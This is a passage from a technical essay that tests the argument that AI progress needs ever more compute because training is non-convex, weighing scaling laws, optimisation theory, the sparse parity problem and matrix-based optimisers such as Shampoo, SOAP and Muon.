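# Does AI progress depend on ever-larger compute because training is non-convex optimisation?

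## The claim and its premises

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights, a training program shows the network some examples, measures how badly it does on them, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that should reduce the error. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the measure of error, called the loss, is how poorly the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Nobody knows how to calculate the best weights directly, so developers repeat this small correction on one set of examples after another, using thousands of chips for weeks or months.

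One explanation of why AI companies keep buying chips starts from how models are trained. The search for good weights is a non-convex optimisation problem, and no general method guarantees an efficient solution to such problems. According to this argument, training will therefore use however much compute is available, so AI progress needs ever more chips and ever larger data centres, and anyone who forecasts hardware demand should plan on that. Some of these steps are textbook material, but others are empirical claims that could well be false and are easy to miss when the argument is stated in one sentence.

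### Weights, loss and gradient

Slides from MIT's Poggio Lab define training in a line: take a dataset and some compute, and minimise an error. The usual tool is the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\, g$$

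Here $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Computing an exact gradient takes a full pass over the training data for every step, and *Review Non-convex Optimization Method for Machine Learning* (2024) points out that this makes plain gradient descent inefficient on large problems. Training programs instead estimate the gradient from a batch of examples and take one step per batch. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the formula above unchanged. AdamW, long the usual choice for language models, keeps running averages of past gradients and gives each weight its own step size.

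Suppose a network has one weight, $w$, and its loss is $w^2$. If training starts at $w = 4$, the slope is 8, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 3.2. The next step moves it to 2.56, and each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to zero. Training approaches zero from any starting point. The curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never dips below it, and on a convex curve every local minimum is also a global one. O'Reilly's *The hard thing about deep learning* gives the single-neuron perceptron as a network with this property. The lecture slides *Nonconvex Optimization* (2021) give another example, the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier.

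Now let the loss be $w^4 - 2w^2 + 0.5w$. This curve has a deep valley near $w = -1.06$, where the loss is about −1.51, and a shallow one near $w = 0.93$, where it is about −0.52. Small downhill steps from $w = -2$ end in the deep valley. Steps from $w = 2$ end in the shallow one and stop there, because the slope is zero and doesn't show that the curve falls lower further left. A person could find the deeper valley by plotting the whole curve when there is only one weight, but nobody can do this with 70 billion weights.

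Non-convexity removes the guarantee that gradient descent will work, but doesn't establish that training fails in practice. A question on the forum LessWrong, *Why does gradient descent always work on neural networks*, is about why networks almost always train successfully with a method that should only be safe on convex functions.

### What a run costs and what it buys

The training compute of a dense language model, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), is roughly

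$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (another word for weights) and $D$ the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it by counting. When a token passes forward through the network, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes $2N$ operations. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, costs about twice as much again. That gives $6N$ per token. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the shortcut against a detailed count for six models and found the two within about 10% of each other. Their own model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, comes out at about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

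Developers choose $N$ and $D$ before the run starts, and the formula does not depend on how hard the search turns out to be. The run ends when its tokens run out, whether or not the loss has reached a minimum. An inefficient search therefore leaves the model with a higher final loss instead of lengthening the planned run. The extra compute becomes apparent only in comparison with what a better method would have needed to reach the same loss.

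Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find out how the final loss depends on $N$ and $D$, and fitted this scaling law:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable, and scaling cannot remove it. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the loss added by finite model size, since even a perfectly trained network with $N$ parameters predicts less well than the ideal predictor. $B/D^{\beta}$ is the loss added by training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. $A$ and $B$ set how large these two terms are, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. Their sum is the reducible loss.

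In Hoffmann and colleagues' derivation, $B/D^{\beta}$ includes all the loss from imperfect optimisation as well as the loss from limited data, and the fit cannot separate the two. The fit also would not reveal a fixed penalty for ending up in a poor local minimum, because a penalty that extra tokens never reduce would inflate the fitted $E$ or $A$ instead. The scaling law therefore gives a rough upper bound on some kinds of optimisation inefficiency but not on others.

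The published constants were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt 240 of the data points from the colours in a published figure and got $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.35$ and $\beta = 0.37$. The source of the discrepancy is a little ironic. Fitting such a law can itself run into local minima, and Hoffmann and colleagues had guarded against them by starting from a whole grid of initial values. Their fitting program failed for a duller reason: a badly chosen loss scale made it stop before it had converged. (Rounding in the published paper made the fit worse still.)

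The correction nearly halves $B/D^{\beta}$ at Chinchilla's size, from about 0.14 with the old constants, unrounded, to about 0.075 with the new ones, out of a total loss near 1.97. If developers split a compute budget $C$ well between parameters and tokens, both penalties fall as $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, which is about $C^{-0.18}$ with the new constants. Ten times the compute then removes about a third of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes nearly fifty times the compute.

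### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the claim about compute needs all of the following, with the last as its conclusion:

1. Training is a non-convex search, with no guarantee of efficiency.
2. A large share of training compute pays for that inefficiency.
3. The inefficiency does not shrink as runs get larger.
4. Developers spend whatever compute a better method saves on more training or more use.
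5. So progress needs ever more compute, and hardware forecasts should assume it.

No single text appears to state the whole argument. Its parts come from different people, several of whom would reject the other parts.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) is the best-known source for the idea that AI progress depends on compute. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) credits it to Amodei and Hernandez. They estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew by a factor of more than 300,000 between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. Doubling every two years would have given a factor of 7. They named algorithms, data and compute as three drivers of progress, and observed that in many areas more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance".

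This supports part of the conclusion but none of the reasoning behind it. Amodei and Hernandez did not mention non-convexity or claim that most of the compute was waste. They attached a list of landmark results that had needed very little compute. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the copy on the company's site, preserves that list in full. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days (one such unit is about $10^{20}$ operations). The paper that introduced Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW descends, used less than 0.0007, even though Adam was a large improvement to the search itself.

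In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) thought that experiments growing at the trend's rate would soon become unaffordable. According to *On AI and Compute*, a post of March 2019, he reasoned that compute per dollar was improving 4 to 12 times more slowly than the trend, so even the largest companies could sustain it for at most roughly two and a half more years. The post also describes Ben Garfinkel's more pessimistic reading, which was that if the progress of those years had required such an enormous increase in compute, each unit of compute had contributed less than people assumed, and further increases should impress them less. *On AI and Compute* responds that capability depends on compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms, and that projects might soon match the compute of a human brain even if the algorithms were worse than hoped.

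Carey's doubt held up for a while. A later check, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021. Growth has since been fast again, though below the 2018 rate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, with training costs rising 3.5 times a year. Developers' budgets limited how much compute they got, however much they could have used.

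A second dispute in 2018 was about whether compute was the bottleneck at all. In Stanford's DAWNBench contest, entrants cut the time to train an image classifier from ten days to under twenty minutes in less than a year. Part of the speedup came from newer and more numerous chips, and the rest from known techniques that few people had bothered to use. Sceptics took this neglect as a sign that compute was abundant and good ideas were scarce. Their opponents answered that researchers neglect savings when extra chips cost less than an engineer's time. That seems right, though limited, and it weakens the contest as evidence for either side because the neglect would then reflect the relative prices of chips and engineers' time.

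Advocates of premises 1 to 3 describe neural networks as greedy optimisers. In their view, gradient descent, like biological evolution, takes whatever local improvement is available and cannot accept a setback now for a better result later. They see learning-rate schedules, momentum and normalisation as patches for this limitation, and say that marginally better solutions take ten to a hundred times more compute, though no measurement backs that figure. They expect brute force to stop yielding progress, rather than demand for chips to grow endlessly, and want research money to go into different algorithms. The same three premises can therefore support a forecast of less hardware, unless something like premise 4 is added.

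In *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, Andrew Trask accepts that much of the compute used today is wasted. He mainly disputes that this waste will persist and that AI progress depends on ever-larger compute. He faults demand forecasts for failing to separate the waste from the compute that AI fundamentally requires.

Persistence, the premise that the inefficiency does not shrink, is probably the premise people examine least. It covers both an inefficiency that stays constant and one that grows with scale. Suppose a better optimiser reaches the same loss with the same model on half the tokens. Since $C = 6ND$, switching to it has the same effect as doubling the compute. If the factor is two at every scale, the switch shifts the loss curve sideways once without changing its slope, and a forecast of yearly growth hardly changes. If the factor grows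 with scale, the slope changes too, and the error in a long forecast grows every year.

Some early evidence counts against the simple view that more weights make training harder by adding local minima where it can get stuck. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss in fewer steps and with fewer tokens than smaller ones. This does not settle how much compute is wasted, because each step takes more compute in a larger model.

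### Three meanings of "absorbs all available compute"

The phrase can mean that most of the operations in a training run are wasted, in the sense that a rival method could reach the same loss with much less compute. The evidence for this would be a head-to-head comparison of well-tuned training runs, preferably at several scales. Theorems about the worst-case hardness of non-convex problems cannot establish it. Even proven waste may come from something other than the loss surface, such as the planning error behind DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. Based on the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a run with a better split between the two could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

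Training also absorbs compute in the sense that more of it always lowers the loss a little. Scaling curves are the right evidence for this, and they support it well over the range that researchers have measured. But convex problems behave this way too, so a slow and endless decline in loss is not evidence of non-convexity. For example, the best estimate of a population's average height from a random sample minimises a squared error, which is a convex problem in one variable. The estimate's typical error falls as one over the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. More measurements would always reduce that error further, even though the problem has no bad local minima. Hoffmann and colleagues compared their exponent $\beta$ with a square-root rate of this kind, taken from the general theory of stochastic methods.

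The loss that remains at the end of a run also doesn't show that the search got stuck, because developers deliberately stop training before the loss is as low as it could get. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best use of a fixed compute budget is to train a very large model and stop well before it converges. Hoffmann and colleagues later corrected the estimate of how large the model should be, but agreed that compute-optimal training stops short of the lowest loss the model could reach.

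The phrase can also be about spending, meaning that someone will use whatever compute a better method frees. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues for this from the way efficiency and investment have risen together. The relevant evidence is budgets, prices and usage after an efficiency gain, not the shape of the loss surface. Companies might still put the savings into larger models if training became convex, and they would put them elsewhere if demand for AI were saturated, even if training remained non-convex.

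It is easy to shift from one sense to another, for instance by citing a scaling curve as proof of waste and then citing that waste as a reason to expect spending. The conclusion can also hold without any of the premises about non-convexity. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* estimates that training a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, now takes 170 times less compute than it originally did. Its author still expects growing compute to remain crucial, partly because finding better algorithms requires compute for experiments.

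## Whether non-convexity is what makes training expensive

The missing guarantee in premise 1 matters for a forecast of compute only if ordinary training runs need more compute because of it. Some problems are intractable in the worst case but take little compute in the cases people actually meet, while some convex problems still take a lot.

### The worst case

The oldest hardness results are about fitting a training set exactly. In 1988 J. Stephen Judd studied whether any weights make a given network produce the right output for every example in a training set. He showed that this question is NP-hard, so an algorithm that answered it efficiently in every case could also be used to efficiently solve a huge family of problems with no known efficient method. O'Reilly reports that the question stays NP-hard even if the network only has to get two-thirds of the examples right. Blum and Rivest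 later proved that training a network with two layers and three nodes is NP-complete, which means it is NP-hard but its solutions are easy to check.

These proofs show only that some training sets are hard to fit with a network of fixed size, but developers can add neurons. If a network has as many hidden neurons as there are training examples, it can usually fit them with random hidden weights and trained output weights. Training only the output weights is a convex problem. Such a network might only memorise its examples, but the ease of fitting it shows that much of the difficulty comes from requiring a network that is barely large enough.

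Finding the lowest point of an arbitrary smooth function is harder still. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017) cites a result by Nemirovski and Yudin that, for functions of $d$ variables with $p$ well-behaved derivatives, getting within $\epsilon$ of the lowest value takes at least on the order of $(1/\epsilon)^{d/p}$ evaluations in the worst case. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $p = 1$ and only 100 weights, that is $10^{100}$ evaluations. Training runs use far fewer, so they must succeed either because the functions they minimise are special in some way or because training doesn't need to reach the global minimum.

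Theorists usually settle for a weaker goal and ask how many steps a method needs to reach an $\epsilon$-stationary point, where the gradient is no larger than $\epsilon$. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) compares the number of steps the best known methods need with the fewest that any method of the same kind could take. The last column below gives the best known method's rate at $\epsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

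| Assumptions about the function | Best known rate | Proven minimum | Steps at $\epsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-convex; gradient changes at a limited rate | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | 10,000 |
| Non-convex; second derivatives also change at a limited rate | $\epsilon^{-7/4}$ | $\epsilon^{-12/7}$ | about 3,200 |
| Non-convex; third derivatives do too | $\epsilon^{-5/3}$ | $\epsilon^{-8/5}$ | about 2,200 |
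| Convex; gradient changes at a limited rate | $\epsilon^{-1}$ | $\epsilon^{-1}$ | 100 |

None of these rates depends on the number of weights, so a larger network doesn't automatically need more steps. Convexity does help when both problems face the same test, here by a factor of 100. But the table assumes exact gradients. With the noisy gradients that batches give, plain SGD can't beat $\epsilon^{-4}$ even on convex functions, according to a result by Drori and Shamir that *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (2019) cites. (Other algorithms do improve on SGD in the convex case.)

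Comparisons between convex and non-convex problems are often misleading because the published rates measure different things. Rates for convex problems usually bound how far the loss is above its lowest value, while rates for non-convex problems bound the size of the gradient. As Carmon and colleagues point out, the gap in loss is normally the more useful measure, and convexity makes it possible to guarantee a small gap efficiently. The gradient can be zero even at a poor solution, such as the bottom of the shallower valley of the two-valley curve $w^4 - 2w^2 + 0.5w$.

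For SGD, the textbook rates are about $1/\delta^2$ steps to get within $\delta$ of a convex function's lowest value, and about $1/\epsilon^4$ steps to bring a non-convex function's gradient down to $\epsilon$. The exponents differ because the two rates use different measures of accuracy, not because non-convexity squares the number of steps. On a smooth function, the squared gradient is at most a constant times the height above the minimum, so a height of about $\epsilon^2$ guarantees a gradient of about $\epsilon$. Substituting $\delta = \epsilon^2$ into the convex rate therefore gives $1/\epsilon^4$ as well.

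### Why training usually works

In 2014 Dauphin and colleagues argued that saddle points, rather than local minima, are the main obstacle in high dimensions. At a saddle point the loss is flat, but it curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. A flat point is a local minimum only if the loss curves upwards in every direction. If the directions behaved like independent coin tosses, about one in $2^{100}$ flat points in 100 dimensions would be a minimum. Real curvatures don't behave this way, so this is only an intuition.

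Gradient descent almost never stops at a saddle. Recht (2016), in *What's so hard about optimizing deep networks?*, used a simple quadratic to show why. In a direction with curvature $a$, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the saddle by $1 - \eta a$. If $a$ is negative, that distance grows exponentially unless it starts at exactly zero. Escape can still be slow, which adds to the compute that training needs. With a curvature of −0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, the distance grows by 0.1% per step, so it takes about 13,800 steps to grow from a millionth to 1.

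More direct evidence came in 2015, when Goodfellow and colleagues trained several networks and measured the loss along a straight line from each network's initial weights to its final ones. The loss mostly fell smoothly along the line, which counts against the idea that training is a long climb over barriers. But the line can be drawn only after training has found the final weights, and a smooth slope to one solution doesn't rule out a much better solution elsewhere. The result is also weak evidence about speed, because the loss never rises on a straight path to the minimum of a convex function either, and descent on convex functions can be very slow.

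Bach (2025), in *Optimization in Machine Learning*, describes a guarantee he proved with Chizat for very wide networks with one hidden layer. The output of such a network is an average over its neurons. The loss is non-convex in the individual weights but convex in the distribution of neurons, meaning the share of neurons with each possible setting of the weights. As the number of neurons tends to infinity, an idealised form of gradient descent reaches the global optimum, provided the initial neurons are diverse enough and meet some technical conditions. The theorem does not give the number of neurons or the time needed.

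Theorists have proved definite convergence rates by changing the problem. If they scale up the network's output enough, they can prove fast convergence even for deep networks, but the neurons' weights then barely change during training. Bach calls this the "lazy" regime. The network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, so the proof leaves out most of what makes deep learning useful. A 2025 result by Dana, Bach and Pillaud-Vivien avoids the lazy regime and needs only about $\log n$ hidden neurons for $n$ examples. However, the inputs must be almost uncorrelated and, for random data, have on the order of $n^2$ dimensions, so a million examples would need about a trillion dimensions each.

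### Loss curves that convex theory predicts

If non-convexity dominated the course of training, a theory that leaves it out should get the loss curves wrong. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, found that it gets their shape right. They took an upper bound on the error of SGD on convex functions and compared it with loss curves from a language model with 210 million parameters. For a constant learning rate $\gamma$ over $T$ steps, the bound is

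$$\frac{D^2}{2\gamma T} + \frac{\gamma G^2}{2}\left(1 + H_{T-1}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the distance from the initial weights to the target, $G$ is an upper bound on the size of the gradients, and $H_{T-1}$ grows like the logarithm of $T$. The first term shrinks as the optimiser moves further, and the second comes from taking large steps with gradients that don't shrink towards zero. The best learning rate balances the two terms, so it falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

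Many developers now keep the learning rate constant for most of a run and then lower it to zero. The loss falls slowly at first and drops suddenly once this cooldown begins. The convex bound has the same sudden drop, and the cooldown removes its logarithmic term. The theory also implies that the popular cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve, needs a peak rate about twice as high as the constant schedule with cooldown, and this matches earlier experiments. Schaipp and colleagues used the bound to choose learning rates for extending the training of models with 124 million and 210 million parameters, and the losses were noticeably lower than when they kept the old rate.

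The conference tutorial *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?* (Schmidt, 2026) reproduces the drop in loss with an even simpler convex function, a quadratic in four variables. Large steps make steady progress along the flat directions but bounce between the walls of the steep ones, which keeps the loss high. When the steps shrink, the bouncing stops and the loss falls to reflect the progress already made along the flat directions.

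This is decent evidence that the pace of training doesn't depend mainly on escaping bad minima, but the theory covers SGD, while the experiments used AdamW on small models. Schaipp and colleagues also set $D$ and $G$ to 1 when they simulated the bound, so it matches the shape of the curves but not the loss itself. If non-convexity doubled the compute needed for every run, the shape could look much the same.

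### Four sources of cost

Bottou and Bousquet divided a trained model's error, above that of the best possible predictor, into approximation, estimation and optimisation error. Estimation error arises because the training data are a finite sample, and optimisation error arises because training stopped before it found the best weights for that sample. In Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, $A/N^{\alpha}$ corresponds to approximation error, and $B/D^{\beta}$ combines estimation and optimisation error.

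Separating optimisation error from estimation error explains why developers tolerate crude optimisers. Suppose there are a billion training examples and enough compute to process two billion. Schmidt points out that this allows either two exact gradient steps or two billion steps on single examples. Each exact step is much better, but nobody would choose to take only two. Reducing the optimisation error to zero is a poor use of compute if the estimation error is still large.

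Non-convexity is only one possible cause of optimisation error. Uneven curvature and gradient noise also cause it, and both occur in convex problems. Information missing from the data causes estimation error, which no optimiser can remove.

#### Uneven curvature

Take a loss with two weights:

$$f(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(10{,}000\,x^2 + y^2\right)$$

This loss is a convex bowl with a single minimum at zero. Its curvature is 10,000 in the $x$ direction and 1 in the $y$ direction, so its condition number, the ratio of the two, is 10,000. With learning rate $\eta$, each step of gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1 - 10{,}000\eta$ and $y$ by $1 - \eta$. If $\eta$ exceeds 0.0002, $x$ overshoots by more each time and the loss grows without bound. The steep direction therefore limits the learning rate, which limits how fast $y$ can approach the minimum.

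The best fixed learning rate is $2/10{,}001$, which brings both weights about 0.02% closer to zero per step. Reaching a thousandth of the starting distance takes about 34,500 steps, even though the problem has no saddles or bad minima. Well-tuned momentum cuts this to a few hundred. Dividing each gradient entry by the curvature in its direction solves the problem in one step. Curvature alone makes plain gradient descent need so many steps, and an optimiser that accounts for it avoids nearly all of them.

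Something similar happens in language models because most words are rare. SGD learns rare words slowly, since their examples contribute little to the average gradient. Adam's separate step sizes let it learn common and rare words at similar speeds. Schmidt describes experiments by Kunstner and colleagues in which Adam beat SGD by a wide margin on language but usually not on images. When they built image datasets with many rare labels, Adam outperformed SGD there too. Rare words would also have small gradients in a purely linear word predictor, whose loss is convex. The Gauss-Newton method, which approximates a full correction for curvature, can be used to measure how much of this slowdown remains in language models.

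#### Gradient noise

A small step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the loss by about $\eta\lVert g\rVert^2$, where $\lVert g\rVert$ is the size of the true gradient. Noise in the estimated gradient can add back up to $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 L\sigma^2$, where $L$ is the largest curvature and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Early in training, the gradient is large and noise has little effect. Later the gradient shrinks but the noise doesn't, so with a constant learning rate the weights keep fluctuating around the minimum. Smaller steps reduce these fluctuations but slow progress. Larger batches also reduce them, but each step then takes more compute.

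Varying the batch size helps separate noise from curvature. In another experiment, Kunstner and colleagues compared Adam with SGD on a problem where Adam normally helps. With small batches Adam had no advantage, but its lead grew as the batches became larger and the noise smaller. So Adam seems to help with curvature and do little about noise. Polyak and Ruppert showed that averaging the weights SGD passes through eventually handles noise near the solution as well as any method can, including methods that use the curvature. Better optimisers therefore can't save much of the compute needed to deal with that noise. The noise won't vanish in language models, because several next words are often reasonable and even a perfect model couldn't predict which one the text contains.

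#### Missing information

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, modelled a learning task as a long list of patterns, with the $k$-th most common appearing in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$. If a pattern appears once in a billion examples on average, a dataset of a billion examples has about a 37% chance of missing it. In this model, the reducible loss falls with the amount of data as $D^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$ when neither model size nor optimisation is the bottleneck. With $\alpha = 1.5$, halving the reducible loss takes eight times as much data. Even with a convex loss and an ideal optimiser, the network would need just as much data, and the compute to process it.

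This explanation rests on strong assumptions, including that the patterns are independent, that they barely interfere with each other during training, and that the network learns common ones first. Zou and colleagues also assume that a pattern always has a sizeable gradient while the network still has much to learn about it, but this assumption fails badly for some problems.

### A hard case: hidden parity

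In the sparse parity problem, a network sees many strings of $n$ random signs, each +1 or −1, and must learn to predict each string's label. The label is the product of the signs at $k$ positions, which are the same for every string but not revealed to the network. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) used this problem in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* to study training when data are plentiful and computation is the bottleneck.

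With $n = 50$ and $k = 3$ there are 19,600 possible secret sets. Each labelled example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so about twenty examples are enough to identify the right set. In general, the number of examples needed grows only as $k \log n$. The difficulty is computational, because a partly correct guess predicts no better than a completely wrong one. A learner that gets two positions right and the third wrong still predicts correctly exactly half the time. With constant noise, the number of computational steps gradient descent needs grows as $n$ raised to a power roughly proportional to $k$, whatever the architecture.

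Barak and colleagues tested small multilayer networks, a simplified Transformer and several less common designs, with $n$ up to 30 and $k$ up to 4. For every combination in their main tests, at least a fifth of the runs at some learning rate found the solution within 100,000 steps, though the Transformer and the smallest networks needed batches of at least 16 examples. In nearly all the designs, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly. The number of steps grew roughly as $n$ to a power proportional to $k$, and the power was higher on larger problems.

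The network makes progress during the plateau, but this progress doesn't affect the loss. If the network were finding the answer by luck, some runs should finish very early, but in a million trials none did. At the start, the gradients for the weights on the secret positions differ slightly from the others. In the case Barak and colleagues worked out in detail, this difference is about $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. Averaging over $m$ examples leaves noise of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the difference stands out from the noise once $m$ reaches about $n^{k-1}$. With $n = 50$, that means about 2,500 examples for $k = 3$ and about $2 \times 10^{15}$ for $k = 10$, ignoring constants. As training continues, the weights on the secret positions slowly grow relative to the others until the network can use them together.

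Widening the network doesn't shorten training much, and beyond a certain width it doesn't shorten it at all. Random search would go faster with more neurons to try in parallel, but the amplification happens step by step.

Making parity learning convex doesn't help, so parity is a poor example of non-convexity making training expensive. A linear model could have one input for every possible set of $k$ positions, and training it would be a convex problem whose solution has a single non-zero weight. With $n = 50$ and $k = 10$, it would need about 10 billion inputs. Barak and colleagues cite a theorem that rules out much smaller sets of fixed features unless the weights become very large. The computation goes into a larger model instead of more training steps. Parity is hard for gradient training because nothing short of the full answer gives a useful signal, and that difficulty remains in the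 convex version.

### How much of language looks like parity?

Barak and colleagues leave open how far language and programming tasks contain subtasks of this kind. Most language probably doesn't resemble parity closely, because knowing only part of the context already improves a prediction. In "the capital of France is", the word "France" alone makes "Paris" more likely, and "capital" alone makes city names more likely. A network can learn each of these clues separately, lowering its loss with each one. Parity is hard in their experiments partly because they drew the signs uniformly at random, which removes all such clues. Other researchers have shown that networks can learn parities efficiently when the inputs have a more helpful structure.

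The last digit of an ISBN is an exception. It is a checksum of the others, so a model using all but one of them can predict it no better than chance if the missing digit could be anything. Encrypted text and some steps in long calculations are similarly all-or-nothing. Such cases make up a small part of ordinary text, so failing at them hardly raises the average loss, although some could matter a lot for what a model can do.

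The smooth scaling curves that Kaplan and colleagues measured don't rule out sudden jumps in learning, because the average over thousands of small skills could be smooth even if a model learned each one suddenly, at a different time. But text often includes intermediate steps. If a document gave the running product after each secret position, a parity of ten signs would become a chain of much easier problems with two signs each. Worked solutions in mathematics do something like this. Reinforcement learning may be closer to parity, since a model can go without any reward until it completes a whole sequence of correct actions.

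### Hard problems in high dimensions

High-dimensional optimisation is still hard in general. If we add up $d$ copies of the two-valley curve, one for each of $d$ weights, the sum has $2^d$ local minima, only one of which is the best. If each weight starts at a random point between −2 and 2, gradient descent leaves a little under half of the weights in the shallow valley, however large $d$ is. So having many dimensions isn't enough to remove bad minima. The networks that developers train must have some further property, and theorists don't fully know what it is. Bach lists as an open problem why two reasonably wide hidden layers are enough to reach the global optimum reliably.

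Networks are trainable partly because people have engineered them to be, through a long series of tricks that Schmidt describes. Careful initial weights keep signals from exploding or vanishing as they pass through the layers. Normalisation makes the loss less sensitive to changes in the weights, and skip connections, which let signals bypass a layer, counter the harmful side effects of normalisation. The optimiser also influences the curvature it meets. With plain gradient descent, the curvature of a network's loss often rises until the learning rate is about as large as it can safely be, which can't happen on a fixed quadratic. Non-convexity does add expense, but much of it probably goes on research, tuning and failed runs, and less on a final run with settings that already work.

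There may also be far better weights that gradient descent never finds. Noiseless parity is a precedent, because Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the secret set in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of $n$, whatever $k$ is. If language had a shortcut like that, most of today's training compute would be wasted. But a little noise in the labels makes elimination fail, and computer scientists believe that the number of steps any method needs for noisy parity grows as a power of $n$ that increases with $k$. Text is noisy too, so noiseless parity is weaker evidence for a shortcut in language than it first appears.

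## How much compute a better optimiser saves

Nobody has found a shortcut like Gaussian elimination for language, but several optimisers reach AdamW's loss with less compute. The compute they save is compute AdamW wasted, so comparing optimisers tests premise 2, that a large share of training compute goes to an inefficient search. Comparing them at several model sizes also bears on premise 3, that the inefficiency doesn't shrink as runs get larger. The relevant measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same performance.

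### What each optimiser does with the gradient

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, and the gradient for a weight matrix $W$ is a matrix $G$ of the same shape. SGD subtracts $\eta G$ from $W$ and uses no information about curvature.

AdamW keeps two running averages for every single weight $w$: $m$, the average of its recent gradients, and $v$, the average of their squares. Its update is

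$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon} - \eta\lambda w$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and the last term, called weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ shortens the steps of weights whose gradients are usually large and lengthens the others. This roughly corrects for curvature, but it treats each weight separately, so it misses steep directions that involve many weights at once.

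A full correction would need to record how the slope for each weight depends on every other weight. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, so the record for that one matrix would have about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries. Shampoo, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps two much smaller matrices instead:

$$L \leftarrow \beta L + (1-\beta)\,GG^{\top}, \qquad R \leftarrow \beta R + (1-\beta)\,G^{\top}G$$

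$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, L^{-1/4}\, G\, R^{-1/4}$$

$L$ records how the rows of the gradient vary together, and $R$ does the same for the columns. In the example they have 33.6 million entries between them. SOAP builds on Shampoo. It takes the eigenvectors of $L$ and $R$, written $Q_L$ and $Q_R$, which are combinations of rows or columns that vary roughly independently of each other. It rotates the gradient into those directions, applies Adam there and rotates the result back:

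$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, Q_L\, \mathrm{Adam}\!\left(Q_L^{\top} G\, Q_R\right) Q_R^{\top}$$

Muon, which Keller Jordan introduced in 2024, stores no curvature estimate at all. It averages recent gradients into a matrix $M$. Any matrix can be split as $M = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ lists the strengths of a set of independent directions. Muon sets all these strengths to one:

$$W \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,W - \eta\, UV^{\top}$$

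Computing the split exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates $UV^{\top}$ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, called Newton–Schulz iteration. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that Shampoo without its running averages gives exactly the same update. Shampoo, SOAP and Muon are all matrix-based optimisers because they rescale the gradient with matrices rather than weight by weight.

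Suppose the gradient of a tiny two-by-two weight matrix is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 50.5 & 49.5 \\ 49.5 & 50.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The gradient of a 2×2 weight matrix might combine a direction of strength 100, in which all four weights change together, with one of strength 1, in which the two diagonal weights change with the opposite sign to the other two. SGD moves 100 times further along the strong direction than along the weak one. Adam without running averages divides each entry by its own size and gets a matrix of ones, so it doesn't move along the weak direction at all. Muon gets the identity matrix and moves equally far in both directions. This helps if the weak direction carries information and hurts if it is mostly noise. Large batches reduce noise, which is one reason to expect matrix-based optimisers to do better with them.

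### A gain that shrinks with model size

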